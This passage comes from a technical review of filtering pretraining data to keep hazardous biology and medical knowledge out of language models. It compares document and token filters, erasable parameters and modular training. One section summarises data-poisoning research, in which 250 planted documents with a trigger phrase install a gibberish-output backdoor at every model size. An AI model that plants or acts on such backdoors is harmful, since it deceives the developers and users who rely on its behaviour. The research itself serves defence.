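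The same weakness could be useful. Much hazardous biology is also needed for vaccines and treatments. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only approved researchers access to a database of sensitive papers, so one filtered model could serve both them and everyone else.

### Why filtering toxic text gives different results

Developers were filtering out toxic text, such as insults and slurs, well before these experiments on weapons, but the filtering didn't reliably make models safer. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a study of how the choice of training text affects models, reported that a developer may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at recognizing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise notes that harmful pretraining data sometimes makes a system safer and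 sometimes less safe.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to training data instead of filtering it out. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. These posts made up as much as 25 percent of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic, using methods including steering, which shifts a model's internal state away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The table shows how toxic the models' replies were on a scale from 0 to 100.

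| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model worse but much easier to correct. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan data, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. The benefit also shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the data.

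Li and colleagues explain this by how a network represents concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal states have dimensions, so different concepts overlap. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length one, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*.

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a concept has a direction to itself, to 1, when it shares its direction with another concept. In a tiny network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data were highly entangled, and became less so when Li and colleagues added more examples of them. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity probably overlaps with directions for harmless concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity would also disturb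 those concepts.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with refusals. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then taught all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems to see whether the refusals would last. After this fine-tuning, the model pretrained on all the text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 percent for the model pretrained only on text rated 0.

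Adding text reduced compliance more than deleting text did. When Maini and colleagues rewrote the moderately harmful text to explain what was wrong with it and added the result to the safe text, compliance fell to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals reduced it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons reduced it to 20 percent.

### Knowledge and tendencies

To reconcile these findings with their own, O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered and an unfiltered model from Maini and colleagues' project. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. They conjecture that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, such as scientific facts, but not general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

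Removing the documents that state a fact keeps a model from learning it, provided nothing else in the corpus implies it. But models don't learn to be rude from any small set of documents. Insults consist mostly of ordinary words, and people quarrel in novels and news reports. A model that has learned to follow instructions will also tend to follow harmful ones unless something stops it.

However, the experiments differ in more than what they removed. Maini and colleagues' strictest filter kept only text with the lowest harm rating, so it excluded moderately sensitive writing about subjects like history, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deleted documents on one branch of science. The teams also measured different outcomes. WMDP counts correct answers, while Maini and colleagues counted how often a model went along with a request. A model that agreed to give instructions for a weapon but gave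 useless ones would look safe on WMDP and unsafe on the other measure. A cleaner test would filter the same corpus in two separate ways, once to remove a tendency and once to remove a body of knowledge, and measure both outcomes each time.

The conjecture also barely covers skills that a model can learn from harmless work, such as planning an experiment. These skills are neither isolated facts nor attitudes, and we can't tell from WMDP results whether filtering the training data would remove them.

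### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers would still want a model trained without dangerous biology to decline questions about weapons rather than make up answers. Filtering could make this refusal training harder if a model needs to know about a subject to refuse properly. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as the forget domain. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on held-out questions of both kinds.

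The result depended on how the pretraining data was filtered. Replacing individual medical words with a placeholder produced a model that refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Another model saw the medical words but was not trained to predict them, and it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model pretrained on data with whole medical documents removed did worst. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned which requests to refuse.

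Rathi and Radford think the first model had an easy task because medical words were almost new to it, so it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. A model trained on less toxic text doesn't have this advantage, because it has seen the words of an insult many times in harmless sentences. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' distinction, and suggests that a model can learn to avoid a body of knowledge it doesn't have.

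Rathi and Radford found evidence for this explanation in the models' internal states. A simple classifier using these states could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but it had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. A developer could therefore probably teach a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but not to refuse one branch of medicine and answer questions about another. Selective refusal is closer to what a developer would want in biology, where questions about making a vaccine or a weapon can use much of the same vocabulary.

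The document filter's failure is harder to explain with O'Brien and colleagues' account. That filter also removed medical knowledge, though less of it, yet the model could not learn to tell medical questions from others. Perhaps enough medical words remained in other documents that medicine was not clearly unfamiliar to the model. O'Brien and colleagues also deleted whole documents, and they didn't train their models to chat or to refuse, so it is unknown whether those models could learn to decline only questions about dangerous biology. The evidence from medicine comes from a single experiment with small models, but it is a reason to test refusals after filtering instead of assuming that each safeguard adds to the other.

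### What developers disclose about released models

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found that none specified what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had judged the result. For example, they report that the published description of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, mentions filtering for safety but doesn't describe the method, the amount of data removed or the measured effect on the models' capabilities.

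The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more specific about the kinds of text removed, but they have little to do with weapons. The developers removed duplicate documents, sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and sensitive personal information from the language model's training data. They left filters designed for "individual harms" to future work. The section on filtering gives no quantities and no comparison with an unfiltered model. A developer that reports "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" may therefore not have removed hazardous biology.

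O'Brien and colleagues attribute the silence about filters to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, since a detailed account of a filter reveals what was in the corpus. Safety is another reason, because someone who wanted the missing knowledge could use a list of deleted documents to find it. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the text their filters had removed, even though it was only a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

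These reasons apply only weakly to summary figures. A developer could publish the share of documents it deleted for each type of hazard, the filter's estimated recall, and the scores of a small filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, without revealing any particular document. Maini and colleagues have proposed something similar for datasets, a standard report card that shows how much of the text falls into each band of harmfulness and how many harmful phrases from various categories appear per million tokens.

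Without such figures, people outside the company can't easily tell whether a model that fails to answer a dangerous question lacks the information or contains it but doesn't output it. Researchers can run a relearning test if the model's parameters are public, but otherwise outsiders have to rely on what the developer tells them.

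## Late 2025 to 2026: finer filters, missed examples and model size

The filters that Chen, O'Brien and their colleagues tested in 2025 kept or deleted whole documents. But hazardous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless pages, so a document filter must either delete the whole page or keep the hazardous sentence. Over the following year, researchers tried filtering individual words and measured how much a model learns from hazardous text that a filter misses. They also measured how the effectiveness of filtering changes with model size, because the models they could afford to train are far smaller than the ones people use.

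### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as their forget domain and trained models on a collection of educational web pages. Some pages mention medicine only in passing, such as one that praises hydroponic farming and mentions salmonella in one sentence. Their classifier found no medical tokens in about 23 percent of the documents, while 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40 percent or so had a little medicine in a text about something else. The true share is probably smaller, because the classifier makes mistakes and a single token wrongly flagged as medical is enough to put a long page in this last group.

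The document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the flagged documents therefore removes about one non-medical token for every medical one, and leaves the medical sentences in the unflagged documents.

To filter tokens, Rathi and Radford needed a label for each one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal states into thousands of features, each of which activates on a particular kind of text. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. Because this was too slow for a whole corpus, they used the labels to train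 a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token, but the training procedure ignores how well the model predicted it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Suppose the classifier flags only "insulin" in the sentence "The nurse gave her insulin before lunch". With loss masking, the model is never trained to predict "insulin", but it still reads the word while learning to predict the rest of the sentence, so it can learn that people take insulin before meals. With removal, it learns only that a nurse gave someone something before lunch.

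### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for minimizing loss with a given amount of computing. All the filters raised the loss on medical articles, and token filters raised it more than document filters. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models with the same loss on medicine, token filtering also harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

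A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because each further reduction takes more computing than the last. They therefore converted it into a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

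A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that the filtered model matches an unfiltered one with a seven-thousandth of its parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, that is 120*N*² for a model with *N* parameters, so the equivalent model size shrinks only with the square root of the slowdown:

- token removal: 1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters
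- document filtering: 1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters and used about 1/890 of the compute of the largest. The 7,000-fold slowdown therefore depends on extrapolating the unfiltered models' loss curve to well below the smallest model's compute. The evidence is much stronger for a slowdown of at least several hundredfold than for the exact figure. The figure for document filtering lies well within the range of the trained models.

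Measuring loss also favours token filtering. Token-filtered models are never trained to predict medical words, so they may give those words very low probabilities even where they have learned something about the subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking has this advantage. They also used their own labelling method to remove non-medical tokens from the test articles, so they measured loss on the kind of token they had trained their filter to find.

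For a fairer test, the researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects, then gave them exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. On the US exam and a third set of medical questions, token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did. Scores this close to chance can't confirm a gap as large as the one between 30 and 7,000, because a model can't do much worse than guessing.

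The difference is clearer in the models' free-form answers to common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, graded each answer on whether it was correct, relevant and in fluent English. Rathi and Radford report that models trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as those trained without filtering, and in one comparison as little as a twentieth as often. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

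When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes, including salmonella. The model trained with loss masking named bullying and social media as causes, and the one trained with removal named cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models took "cold" to mean a low temperature. The document-filtered model had kept a rough outline of the subject, which could be useful to someone even if the details were wrong.

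### What a model learns from the text that gets through

Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they made the classifier worse on purpose by flipping each of its decisions with probability *r*. Its error rate then becomes

0.89*r* + 0.11(1 − *r*) = 0.11 + 0.78*r*.

Flipping 5 percent of the filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11 to about 15 percent and puts back one in twenty of the medical tokens it would have caught. The researchers trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each error rate. They found that the slowdown fell steeply with the first additional errors and then levelled off, so a small number of mistakes removes much of a filter's effect.

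Random flips let through a small sample of everything in the subject, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as an unusual dialect or a new technique with its own vocabulary. It might remove most topics in a subject completely and leave one almost untouched. Filtering could then look more effective than in the flipping experiment when measured by average loss on the subject, even though the model could answer questions about the missed topic.

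When Rathi and Radford set their classifier to flag text on weaker evidence, it removed more medical text but also raised the trained model's loss on other subjects. They argue that large enough models can learn those subjects from the harmless text that remains.

Rathi and Radford also found that classifiers with higher test scores generally made better filters when each was set to flag exactly 20 percent of tokens. Chen and colleagues' highest-scoring classifier had made their worst filter, perhaps because they tested it on synthetic documents, while Rathi and Radford tested theirs on pages from the same collection as their training corpus.

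Filtering also works better when it starts early in training. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40 percent of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective. Similarly, in Feldman and Zhang's experiment on images, leaving examples out of only the last stage of training made almost no difference.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed text more directly. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set how much Spanish the filter missed. The loss on Spanish fell quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text, so the models were learning the language from what remained.

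Like the scraps of French from which GPT-2 learned to translate, the leftover Spanish probably taught the models more than leftover text on a subject made up of unrelated facts would have. We therefore can't use the experiment to calculate how many hazardous documents a filter can safely miss.

### Choosing text by its measured effect

Even a perfect classifier for medical text could miss text that teaches medicine without looking medical. One alternative is to choose what to delete by measuring how much each token improves a model's performance in the forget domain. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes software for making such measurements. One of its methods, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate how the result would change if an example counted for slightly less.

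MAGIC is much more accurate than the influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used, at least in small experiments. Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of retraining a small model 400 times on different data. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right. Grosse and colleagues' approximation scored 0.26.

They then fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to hazardous biology, and scored every token by its effect on the model's answers to biology questions. When they deleted the most influential 10 percent of tokens and repeated the fine-tuning, the loss on those questions was 0.062 higher than with all the tokens, compared with 0.003 higher when they deleted a random 10 percent.

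This is good evidence that a few tokens contribute far more than the rest. It doesn't show that choosing tokens by measured influence works better than using a good classifier, because the only comparison was with random deletion. A developer would also have to train a model on the hazardous text first, then trace the effects back through the whole run to measure which parts mattered. That is practical for 130 million tokens but much harder for a pretraining corpus thousands of times larger.

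### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can be erased

Shilov and colleagues proposed training on the hazardous text but storing what the model learns from it in parameters that the developer later erases. They reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain, about 2 to 3 percent of its components. Training then treats each document according to its label:

1. Text labelled as forget-domain changes only the reserved parameters.
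2. Text that is confidently labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. All other text, including any forget-domain text that the classifier missed, trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Most missed text falls under the third rule. Once the labelled text has made the reserved parameters good at the subject, the missed text mostly changes those parameters too, rather than spreading its content throughout the model. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different kinds of text changed each part of a model.

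In the Spanish experiment, the researchers expressed leakage as an equivalent amount of ordinary training. One model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, a fifth of all the Spanish in the data. After they erased its reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was about 0.7 percent (965,000 / 144,000,000). For a document filter, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns from missed text in the normal way.

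They also trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. They added no artificial errors, but articles on other subjects contain some biology. They report a compute penalty, the percentage of training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still match the treated model's loss. On biology, the penalty was 95 percent for a filter that deleted only biology articles, 96 percent for one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and 99 percent with erasable parameters. These penalties correspond to slowdowns of about 20, 25 and 100 times.

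Like token filtering, erasing parameters can push the probability of every biology word close to zero, which raises the loss even if the model still ranks the best-fitting biology word above the others. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting each word's overall probability before measuring the loss. The effect of erasure remained, and it was spread over many biology words instead of coming from a few extreme failures.

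The main drawback is that the model learns everything else more slowly. On general knowledge, the method had a compute penalty of about 6 percent, although Shilov and colleagues also give it as 5 percent. Filtering had no such penalty in this experiment because the filtered models used the same total compute to train on more text about other subjects.

The version that erased biology most thoroughly was already poor at biology before erasure, with a penalty of 85 percent. A developer who wanted a capable version for approved researchers would need looser settings. One such setting gave a biology penalty of 30 percent before erasure and 88 percent after.

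### One training run for several versions

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a related method for developers who want several versions of a model. Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of permitted subjects. Roland and colleagues instead add a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. Text on a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module, but only sometimes trains the shared part of the network. The developer can later switch the modules on or off in any combination.

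They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each subject made up about 0.25 percent of the training text. With accurate labels, an 800-million-parameter model with its modules switched off closely matched models trained separately on filtered data. It could replace five filtered models with about a fifth of the training compute.

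Roland and colleagues then hid the labels on half of the training text for models with 400 million parameters. They measured each result as a compute ratio, the share of an unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means nothing was removed, and lower is better on the subject to be forgotten. Filtering scored 0.85 because the unlabelled half of the sensitive text stayed in the corpus. The modular model scored 0.60.

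The table puts the results of all three teams on the scale of compute slowdown.

| Experiment | Forget domain's share of the data | Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | 18% of documents | Document filter | 30 |
| | | Token removal | 7,000 |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | 3.7% of tokens | Two document filters | 20 and 25 |
| | | Erasable parameters | 100 |
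| Roland and colleagues, 400 million, half the labels missing | 0.25% of tokens per subject | Filter | 1.2 |
| | | Modules switched off | 1.7 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Roland and colleagues compared each model with earlier points in a single training run, while the other teams compared each of theirs with smaller models, and only Roland and colleagues deliberately hid labels. The forget domain's share of the data probably also explains part of the difference. Slowdown measures how much an unfiltered model gains from forget-domain text, and it gains less when its training data contains little of that text. Hazardous text is likely to be rarer than medicine on educational web pages, so even a very good filter might produce only a small slowdown in average loss, and developers should not expect figures in the thousands.

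Unlike filtering, both alternatives leave the developer with a model that contains the hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues showed that gradually turning a module back up restores the ability it holds. Anyone who stole all the parameters would get that ability too, and a developer would have to delete the modules before publishing the parameters.

The methods also depend on separating dangerous abilities from useful ones. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible if the two overlap heavily. They don't know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

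### Whether filtering works better on larger models

So far, the measured effect of filtering has grown with model size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, both document and token filtering caused a larger slowdown in larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same trend for filtering and for their own method in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* addresses the same question for protein language models.

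Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the trend. A small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning how English sentences and scientific papers work, which it can also learn from other text. A larger model has already learned these patterns, so more of its further improvement comes from learning virology, the only part that filtering removes.

If this is right, the gap widens because *unfiltered* models get better at the subject, and larger filtered models may still know more about it than smaller ones. Suppose that, as compute *C* grows, the loss on the forget domain falls as *aC*^(−α) without a filter and more slowly, as *bC*^(−β), with one. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered one:

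matching compute = (*a*/*b*)^(1/α) · *C*^(β/α).

The slowdown is *C* divided by the matching compute, so it grows as *C*^(1 − β/α). But the matching compute also grows as long as β is above zero.

For example, document filtering left a 1.8-billion-parameter model with the medical loss of an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. Suppose the slowdown rose from 30 to 300 for a model ten times larger. The filter would appear ten times more effective, but the filtered model would now match an unfiltered one with about 1 billion parameters. The slowdown would have to reach 3,000 for the larger model to stay at the 330-million level. A developer worried about a fixed level of dangerous ability should therefore look at what the filtered model can do rather than how far it lags behind an unfiltered one.

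The trend in slowdown could also reverse, because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective up to some model size and then less effective, as models become able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models will need more accurate filters, but Casper and colleagues consider this unclear.

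Larger models also usually train on more text, so the same filter misses more hazardous documents. For example, if one in 10,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million is hazardous, a filter with 98 percent recall misses 200 of the 10,000 hazardous documents. If a model ten times larger trains on ten times as much text, the filter misses 2,000.

Rathi and Radford's results already include this effect because they used the same classifier at every model size, and the slowdown still grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues' results on size mostly don't include it, because they sorted text by its source and knew which documents belonged to each subject. They hid labels at only one model size. Their trend up to 5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a filter misses examples.

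### Planted documents and missed ones

The main evidence that a fixed number of documents can affect a model of any size comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

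The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German, and the result again depended on the number of documents, not their share of the data.

This fits well with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. If that model also trains on ten times as much text, it needs about 70 percent (10/14) as many statements of each fact, so the required number changes little while the required share of the text falls sharply. If hazardous facts behave the same way, a filter with constant recall will protect larger models less and less, because it will miss more statements while the number a model needs stays about the same.

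However, planted documents are easier to learn from than missed ones. All 250 contain the same simple rule, whereas 250 missed documents might each contain a different fact. The trigger also appears nowhere else, so the model rarely learns anything from ordinary text that conflicts with the rule. Even so, the German-switching attack gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text.

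Most importantly, a model learns from the planted text when to do something that it can already do or that takes no skill, such as writing gibberish, whereas it would have to learn how to do something new from hazardous text that a filter missed. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Their result shows that a tiny share of the data can matter, but 250 isn't an estimate of how many hazardous documents a filter can miss.

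Related knowledge from harmless text can help a model learn from the hazardous text that a filter misses. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any code in Rust, a programming language. When it was then trained on unfiltered text, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens. An unfiltered model trained from scratch needed 450 million tokens to reach the same level. Rust has a lot in common with other programming languages, which makes it easier to learn from little data. But the result suggests that a few missed documents could teach much more to a model that already knows related subjects well.

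Filtering may also be harder for larger models because good labels are harder to get. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they note that such a gap gets harder to find as models grow. A developer training the most capable model yet has no better model to label its data. Weak labels may be less of a problem for token filters than for document filters. When Rathi and Radford trained a larger classifier on a weak classifier's labels, it labelled tokens more accurately than the weak classifier did, but documents less accurately.

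An experiment could separate the effect of model size from the effect of missed text. Researchers would add varied documents about an invented technical subject to the training data of two series of models of increasing size. They would keep the number of documents fixed in one series and their share of the data fixed in the other, then test each model on questions that only those documents answer. If larger models learned more of the subject from the same number of documents, developers would need to improve their filters' recall with each new generation.

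## 2026: what filtering costs in other abilities

A filter that catches most of the hazardous text usually deletes a lot of harmless text too. In experiments so far, this has barely affected performance on subjects far from the forget domain, but has sometimes reduced it on closely related subjects. Most of these experiments measured averages over many questions or documents, which can hide the loss of rare but useful knowledge.

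### Nearby and distant subjects

Four of the studies already described tested what their filtered models could still do. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add a fifth set of results in *DETER*. They ranked educational web pages by medical content, removed the highest-ranked ones until 20 percent of the tokens were gone, and trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters on the rest. They tested these models partly by task loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to exam questions.

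| Study | What the filter removed | Share removed | Nearby subjects | Distant subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons-related text | Not stated | Chemistry and biology: no significant drop | Prose, code, general knowledge: no significant drop |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | Hazardous biology | 8.4% of documents in pretraining, 9.4% in annealing | School and college biology: minor change | Average of four general tests: 56.1 to 55.5 |
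| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | Hazardous biology | 8.4% and 5.0% | Minor change | 56.1 to 57.9 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 18% of documents, or only the medical tokens | Biology: slight loss | Other subjects: no noticeable change |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak filter | Biology | 3.7% of tokens | Medicine, chemistry, environment: worse | Slightly better |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | Biology and the three nearby subjects | Over 3.7% of tokens | Worse still | Slightly better |
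| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 20% of tokens | Biology task loss: up 0.30 to 0.49 | Loss on general text: down 0.02 to 0.03 |

Performance on subjects far from the filtered material can improve because most of these teams kept the total amount of training fixed. When Glarou and Jaggi removed 20 percent of the tokens, their models trained on 25 percent more of everything else.

The extra training didn't make up for the losses in nearby subjects. The weak filter that Shilov and colleagues used deleted only articles labelled as biology, yet the model also got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It had evidently been learning those subjects from the biology articles too. When Glarou and Jaggi set out to remove medicine from their models, task loss on biology rose by about a quarter to a third as much as task loss on medicine.

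The damage probably depends on how much a filter removes. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively did the most harm to chemistry and biology. The setting in the table did no significant harm to either subject, but it left two-thirds of the measured weapons knowledge in place. Their mathematics results were noisy, with scores rising at some settings and falling at others.

Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in O'Brien and colleagues' averages comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1 on it and the weakly filtered model scored 54.1. But the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 51.9 elsewhere in the same paper, so the test is a poor guide to small differences. Without LAMBADA, the average is 59.0 for the unfiltered model, 59.2 with the weak filter and 58.3 with the strong one. The strong filter's largest loss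 was 1.7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

### What 44 percent precision means

Shilov and colleagues attribute the 44 percent precision and 98 percent recall mentioned earlier to O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. In the original paper, those figures are for the filter's first stage, the list of technical terms.

The 44 percent also comes from an unusual test set. Of its 30,330 documents, 10,809 (36 percent) were hazardous, a far larger share than in any real corpus. The term list caught about 10,600 of these and wrongly flagged about 13,500 harmless documents. Roughly half of those mistakes were unavoidable, because O'Brien and colleagues had taken 6,637 of the harmless documents from web pages that the list had already flagged.

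Those web pages are a better guide to what the list does to a real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues asked a large language model to judge about 75,000 pages that the list had flagged, and it rated only 11.4 percent of them hazardous. In pretraining, the list flagged 8.42 percent of 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million. The amount of harmless text among them depends on which precision figure is right:

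| Precision | Hazardous documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Harmless deletions as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 15.2 million | 19.3 million | 4.7% |
| 11.4% | 3.9 million | 30.6 million | 7.5% |

The second row, which implies that 0.96 percent of the corpus was hazardous, is probably closer to the truth. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier to delete only the flagged documents it rated at least 50 percent likely to be hazardous, it deleted 0.94 percent of the corpus. The two figures aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on the large model's judgments. But if they are roughly right, the term list deleted about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one.

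A developer could therefore avoid deleting most of the harmless text by using the classifier at that setting. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model this way but left it out of their main tests, so it is hard to say how much more hazardous biology it learned.

### Whether careful filtering is affordable

The most careful filter would have a large language model read every document. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If the reader has *R* parameters and the new model has *P*, then

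cost of reading / cost of training = 2*R* / 6*P* = *R* / 3*P*.

For a reader with 70 billion parameters and a new model with 6.9 billion, reading the corpus would cost about 3.4 times as much as training the model. For a new model that uses 1 trillion parameters on every token, it would add only about 2 percent. If the reader checked only the documents that a term list had flagged, as in O'Brien and colleagues' design, the added cost would fall to about 28 percent for the small model and 0.2 percent for the large one. (This assumes that flagged documents are of average length. They may be longer, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms.)

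O'Brien and colleagues used a much smaller classifier, and their whole filter added at most 0.83 percent to the compute used for training. About half of that went to generating training documents for the classifier, which a developer could reuse for later models.

Precise filtering therefore looks expensive for academic groups but cheap for the largest developers. But using a more capable model doesn't guarantee a better filter, as Chen and colleagues found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. O'Brien and colleagues expect ordinary engineering to make filters more precise. That seems likely for plainly harmless documents, such as sports pages that mention Covid, and less likely for research that is both useful and dangerous.

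### When unfiltered text wins

Developers also filter their data for quality, removing pages that seem repetitive, garbled or uninformative. Quality filters usually delete far more than hazard filters do. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether quality filtering still helps when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited text.

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept pages containing at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", which left 50.4 percent of the text. The strictest, a standard recipe called DCLM-Baseline, left 2.1 percent. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for varying lengths of time, often repeating the same text many times. For each version,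 they compared the lowest loss the models could reach on three collections of English text, regardless of how much compute it took.

The smallest model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, and showed no sign that this would change with more training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The strictest filter did worse partly because it left only about 14 million tokens, but the unfiltered text still gave better results when Mohri and colleagues increased that version to 100 million tokens.

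How much training it takes for unfiltered text to give better results than filtered text depends on the amount of text and the size of the model. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with the output of RefinedWeb, a filtering recipe that keeps 13 percent of the text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text became better after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, it became better on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

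The researchers also added junk to the unfiltered sample. Random strings of letters made small models worse but did less harm as models grew. The researchers also tried extra web pages with their words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the ordinary text by eight to one. At that ratio it did worse, though the gap was still closing when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled page still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

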